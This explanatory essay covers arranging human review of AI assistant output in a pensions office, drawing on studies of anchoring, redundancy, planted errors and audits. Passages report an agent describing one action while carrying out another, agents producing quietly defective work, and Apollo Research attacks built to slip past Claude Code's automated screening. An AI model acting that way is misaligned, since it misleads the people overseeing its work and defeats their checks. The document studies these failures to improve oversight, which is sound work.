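The clerk also needs the pensioner's file, the current rates and a way to see which of these the assistant used. That information is of little use to a clerk who can't work out a pension by hand. All three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment had the authority to stop it, but they misunderstood how the software worked, so a stricter warning about their responsibility would probably have changed nothing.

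The person responsible for the output needs the authority to refuse it in practice as well as in the job description. The nurse in San Francisco doubted the dose of 38½ tablets but gave it anyway. An office can find out how much authority its clerks have by checking what happened the last few times one of them held back a letter. If the clerk had to explain a missed target, the others will have noticed and may be less willing to hold letters back themselves.

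Even a clerk with all of this can't be responsible for a mistake in the table of rates. The person who loads the table should be, and needs time to check it.

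## Which ways of arranging review catch more mistakes?

A clerk with enough time, information and authority can still read a wrong draft and approve it. How many wrong drafts the clerk stops also depends on how the office arranges the review. These are the main options, and an office can combine several of them:

| Arrangement | How it might catch more | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The reviewer has their own answer to compare | Most of the time the assistant was meant to save |
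| Confidence signals | The reviewer looks harder at doubtful cases | Confident errors may get less attention |
| Reviewing plans | One considered decision replaces dozens of small ones | Nobody checks whether the agent follows the plan |
| Watching and interrupting | The reviewer steps in only when something looks wrong | Errors that look normal get through |
| Automated screening | A program doesn't get tired | People never see what the program misses |
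| A second reviewer | Another person may notice what one missed | Twice the time, and more false corrections |
| Planted errors | Staff expect errors, and the office learns its catch rate | Preparation, and the risk of sending one out |
| Random audits | An auditor can find errors that everyone approved | Rare errors take a long time to turn up |
| Limits on volume | Each item gets enough time | Less output or more staff |

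### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking reviewers to commit to an answer first should prevent this. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American doctors, who had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. One group saw diagnoses from a customized GPT-4 before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then gave the model their answers and could revise them.

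The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. But the group that saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

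Doctors who judged first may have done worse because the model anchored on their diagnoses, which made its second opinion less useful. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, even though the model had been told to disregard them, and 3% of the time when the model had gone first. An office could keep the assistant and the clerk from anchoring on each other's answers by having the assistant work from the file alone and hiding its answer until the clerk has written one down. The trial didn't test this arrangement.

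The trial also had no planted errors, and the model averaged 87% on its own, so following it was usually a good idea. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the model's opinion raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial provides little evidence about those cases.

To save time, a clerk in the pensions office could judge first only in disputed cases and a random sample of the others.

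### Confidence signals and explanations

Showing reviewers how sure the AI is should help them decide where to look, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) ran experiments comparing several kinds of AI help for people labeling items. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgment and confidence did worse than people with no help. The estimated effect would reduce the accuracy of someone who is right 70% of the time alone to about 62%.

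That doesn't prove the confidence figure caused the harm, because the estimated drop in some conditions without it was almost as large, though it just missed statistical significance. The biggest drop came when people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgment together, which would take the same person from 70% to about 52%. Adding confidence to these made little difference. People may find a wrong answer harder to reject when it comes with a complete argument.

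Explanations don't always mislead reviewers. In the Los Angeles court trial, Worledge and colleagues found that the law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The students could check its quotations against the case file, which is easier than judging whether an argument is sound.

A warning can also make people reject more advice without making them better at choosing what to reject. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. Varying how detailed the advice was and whether it came with an explanation changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

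Suppose a warning on every draft raises a clerk's catch rate by 10 percentage points and the false correction rate from 1% to 2%. In the first pensions office, where the assistant gets 5% of letters wrong, the clerk catches five more wrong letters per 1,000 but spoils 9.5 more right ones. In the second office, where the assistant gets 12% wrong, the clerk catches 12 more and spoils about nine more, so the warning reduces total errors only there.

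### Plans, single steps and interruptions

An agent can ask for approval of each action or present a plan for the whole task. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People might examine a plan more carefully because it arrives at a natural pause and they can compare it with what they asked for, while a single command may mean little by itself.

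Rejection and approval rates don't measure how many errors people catch. Someone who reviews 100 plans, rejects 39 good ones and approves the only dangerous one has a high rejection rate but has caught no errors. To compare reviewing plans with reviewing single commands, an experimenter would have to plant the same danger in a plan for some users and in a single command for others.

An agent can also make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. In preliminary research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent error was that the agent described one action and carried out another, so approving the description would not have prevented the error.

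Experienced users often stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

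That may be right, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. New users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. The people still using the product after 750 sessions may also differ from those who stopped using it. And many interruptions aren't about errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

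Studies suggest that people who oversee an agent can still miss its mistakes. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* overlooked where the agent had first gone wrong because they saw it carry on and expected it to correct itself later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long log of the agent's steps with summaries in between.

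In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or quietly defective. Those who missed the quiet defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks, which could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. A clerk who supervises an agent may therefore need a specific test, such as recalculating one widow's pension from each batch, rather than a general instruction to watch for mistakes.

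### Letting a program screen first

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a separate program to decide which of the agent's actions to block. In the study where testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 89%. Its performance did not decline over long sessions.

In the same study, blocking a command whenever either auto mode or the tester objected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would still have had to answer every request. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people as well.

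Auto mode also catches most deliberate attacks, but after improvements it still missed 7% of those that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so different kinds of work could explain some of that gap. None of these figures shows how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, the equivalent of a false correction.

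Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if a person examines a few such changes closely, but not if the changes are mixed in with 50 routine requests. A screening program can make close review possible by reducing the number of items a person has to check. Suppose 50 of the pensions office's 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the program flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The clerk then receives about 88 drafts, of which 40 are wrong, so errors are no longer rare. Spending ten minutes on each draft takes about 15 hours, instead of 167 for all 1,000. If the clerk now catches 70% of the errors in the flagged drafts, that stops 28 wrong letters, compared with 20 when the clerk skimmed all 1,000 and caught 40%.

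The other ten wrong drafts go out unread, and they may contain similar kinds of errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, so AI checkers may share people's difficulty with missing text. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would probably have increased with every system added.

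Pooling helped because the systems made partly different mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A different type of checker may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that their errors still coincided, even with more advanced versions. An office that checks a model's work with another version of the same model should expect less protection than the two separate catch rates suggest.

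AI reviewers can also check less when they expect few errors. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts that might contain one wrong figure, and it could check every line of a draft with nine lookups. When 30% of the drafts had an error but the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft. At the prices the prompt set for lookups and missed errors, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong, so checking less was sensible given the false 3% rate. An office can prevent this by requiring all nine lookups every time, which is easier with a program than with a clerk.

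### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

The most familiar way to catch more mistakes is to add a second reviewer. The clerk in the first pensions office misses 60% of wrong drafts. If a second clerk also misses 60%, and their misses are independent, both will miss 36% of the wrong drafts (0.6 × 0.6).

Their misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everybody. A correlation of 0 means that one clerk's miss makes the other's no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same errors. If each clerk misses a share *m* and the correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is:

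*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If the two clerks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.36 + 0.12 = 48% of errors. If each clerk also relaxes because the other is there, and misses 75%, the pair misses about 66%, more than the 60% one careful clerk would miss alone. If they relaxed but their misses were independent, the pair would miss 56%, still slightly better than one careful clerk.

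The second clerk can also spoil correct letters. The last column of this table uses the first office's other rates (5% of drafts are wrong, and each clerk spoils 1% of correct drafts) and assumes that neither clerk repairs what the other spoils.

| Reviewers | Each misses | All miss | Letters that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 60% | 3.95% |
| Two, independent | 60% | 36% | 3.69% |
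| Two, correlation 0.5 | 60% | 48% | 4.29% |
| Two, correlation 0.5, both relaxing | 75% | 66% | 5.17% |

Even two clerks who work as hard as before can therefore send out more wrong letters than one. Most of the problem disappears if the second clerk can't change a letter and can only return it with a question. If this keeps spoiled letters at their old level, the totals for the three pairs fall to 2.75%, 3.35% and 4.23%, and only the pair that relaxes does worse than a single clerk.

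### Why more checkers can mean less safety

Scott Sagan, who had tested the two accident theories against the record of US nuclear weapons, described the same problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay by the design researcher Donald Norman, summarizes three reasons:

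1. Common-mode failure. Supposedly separate safeguards fail together, as when one accident cut all the hydraulic lines of a DC-10 airliner. This is the correlation in the formula.
2. Shirking. Each person checks less because others are checking too. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down.
3. Overcompensation. People take more risks because they feel protected. A pensions office might load its table of rates less carefully because two clerks will read every letter.

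Norman added a fourth reason, that dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down. According to Anthropic, for example, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the instructions an agent gives directly to the computer.

The size of these effects matters a lot. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined Sagan's example of shirking, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then best, at 84% effectiveness, and six are useless. But if each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly beyond that. Bunn pointed out that there was no public data for choosing between such models and recommended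 measuring with mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two, but a simulation also depends on assumptions about how strong the mechanisms are.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who expected only the team's result to count checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as those working alone, and the pair did better than one person. An office that records only "approved by two clerks" is using the first, less effective arrangement.

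The review *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies from outside health care, none of which showed that two people detected errors better than one. How the pair works may matter. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people looked for misrouted trains in pairs, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. The experiment compared only these two kinds of pair, so it doesn't show that either is better than one person checking alone.

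Hospitals have long used double-checks for dangerous drugs. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs given when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. At that rate, it takes about 1,160 double-checks to prevent one error. That effort may be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for a routine letter. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses often check inconsistently because of interruptions, heavy workloads or the lack of a second nurse, and cautions that a signed form doesn't prove the second nurse checked independently.

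### Planted errors, audits and limits on volume

Planting errors in a simulation can reveal skipped checks that don't show up on a signed form. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a simulation with hidden hazards. They found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Only 60% noticed that the patient's wristband didn't match the record.

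An office can do the same by slipping wrong drafts into the clerks' queue. This might also keep clerks alert, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. Each planted draft needs a hidden mark that stops the system from sending it, and the office needs to test that the mark works. The planted errors should include omissions and misapplied rules as well as typing mistakes, or the measured catch rate will be too high. Clerks should receive their own results, given the experiments on shared monitoring. But if managers use the results to punish people, clerks will have a reason to warn each other about planted drafts.

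Random audits can find errors that the office didn't think to plant. Federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require them at US laboratories that screen for cervical cancer. A second qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases judged negative before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include random cases and some from patients at higher risk. When the laboratory finds a cancer or serious precancerous change, it must also recheck that patient's negative slides from the previous five years.

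A 10% audit in the pensions office would cover 25 of its 250 letters a month. If 4% of letters are wrong, the audit will find only about one error a month, even if the auditor misses none. But it could find an outdated rate for widows' pensions much sooner than the clerk in the earlier example, who took an average of five months to notice. If ten letters a month use that rate, the first month's audit has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. The auditor has to check the letters against the official rates, though, not the office's own table.

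The laboratory rules also bar anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and that many must be spread over at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes per slide. Proposed standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, would lower the limit for gynecologic slides to 80, or six minutes each. The federal rule forbids laboratories to treat the maximum as a target. It also requires them to set a limit for each person, based partly on the errors found in the 10% recheck, and to reassess it at least every six months.

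This is a good model for reviewing AI output because it ties workload to measured performance. A clerk whose catch rate drops gets fewer drafts instead of another reminder to be careful. But having a rule doesn't show that it works, and the right number could be very different for letters than for slides. An office could find out by varying how many drafts clerks receive per hour and comparing how many planted errors they catch.

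### The five habits as working practices

The five habits that researchers described in high-reliability organizations suggest further practices. Most of them come from other industries and lack trials with AI assistants:

| Habit | Practice in an office with an AI assistant | Evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Log every wrong draft that a clerk catches, and plant others | Planted errors tested as a way to measure catch rates; near-miss logs borrowed |
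| Reluctance to simplify | Get separate opinions from people and from different AI systems | Partly tested; pooled AI systems found more planted errors |
| Sensitivity to operations | Look at each week's letters as a group for unexplained changes | Borrowed |
| Commitment to resilience | Keep spare hours in the schedule, and practice without the assistant | Borrowed from aviation and nuclear power |
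| Deference to expertise | Let anyone stop a batch, and let the person who knows the rules best decide when to resume | Borrowed; one case study in automated trading |

Reporting near misses takes little effort, and if clerks keep making the same correction, the office could use a log of them to find a set-up error. Slack is hard to keep because spare hours look like waste until something goes wrong, but an office with good records needs less of it. Suppose the office discovers that it has used an outdated rate for five months. If it recorded which rate each letter used, a clerk needs to recheck about 50 letters, which takes a little over eight hours. If it didn't, the clerk may have to recheck all 1,250, which takes more than 200 hours.

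An office that gives people the right to stop the work needs to prepare more when an agent makes payments. It should decide in advance how to stop the work safely, for example by finishing payments that haven't changed since last month and holding the rest.

### Measuring the result in one organization

An office cannot tell from this evidence whether its own mistakes have fallen or moved. It needs to compare its own figures from before and after the assistant arrived, using enough letters to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 8% to 4%, it would need to check about 550 letters, more than two months' worth, from each period. The same people should check both sets, without knowing which letters the assistant drafted. If the assistant has changed the mix of cases that clerks handle, the office should compare similar cases.

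Whoever finds a mistake should record where it entered and how serious it was, using definitions of "serious" that the office wrote beforehand. The following invented figures show what a count per 1,000 letters might look like:

| Where the mistake entered | Before: minor | Before: serious | After: minor | After: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the letter by hand | 72 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting up the assistant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
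| Giving it the wrong information | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Accepting a wrong draft | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Spoiling a right draft | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 72 | 8 | 41 | 11 |

The total number of mistakes has fallen by about a third, but serious mistakes have risen from 8 to 11. That rise could easily be chance, so the office would need more letters before concluding that the assistant had made serious mistakes more common. Even so, two-thirds of the set-up mistakes are serious, so a second check of the table of rates might do more good than another check of the drafts.

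Finished letters can't show how clerks use the assistant's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method that needs the person's answer both before and after they see the AI's. It sorts the cases in which one was right and the other wrong:

| First answers | Person keeps their answer | Person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
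| Person wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This method requires the clerk to do the work twice, so an office could use it on a small sample. If most cases fell in the bottom left, that would suggest clerks are ignoring good advice, as the lung pathologists did, while most in the top right would suggest they trust the assistant too much.

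The office can then estimate the catch rate by planting errors in drafts. If clerks catch 16 of 40 planted drafts, the estimate is 40%, give or take about 15 percentage points. The office could plant a few each week and combine the results over several months, but it should keep different types of error separate, because a good average could hide the fact that clerks never notice a missing appeal deadline.

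The last thing to measure is how well people manage when the assistant fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why good everyday results don't predict this. In its example, an organization with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but lets its staff's skills fade because staff add so little during that time. When the checker first fails, they catch only 21.5% of errors. An organization with a weaker checker catches 86.8% in normal times and 75.0% after the failure. These figures come from assumptions rather than observed workers, but the incentive to let skills fade is real enough to test for.

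Retraining after a failure may come too late. If training takes four months to take effect and people lose 10% of their skill each month, Gan and Gan's formula implies that staff must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum the office needs. Some industries therefore require regular practice. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings within 90 days. These rules set a minimum amount of practice, but an office also needs to know whether that amount is enough.

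The office could run two drills. In the first, the manager announces that the assistant is unavailable for a day, and clerks write and check letters by hand. Some of the letters they check contain planted errors. The clerks' speed and error rate show how much skill they have kept. If they miss too many errors, the office can practice more often or tell clerks to query anything doubtful during an outage. In Gan and Gan's example, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct items instead of 5% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

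The second drill is unannounced. On a copy of the system with invented pensioners, the manager makes the agent stop picking up one type of address change and records how long the clerks take to notice, find the cause and process the missed changes by hand. If that takes nine days and the real system receives 20 such changes a day, a similar failure could leave 180 people with the wrong address before the office fixed it.
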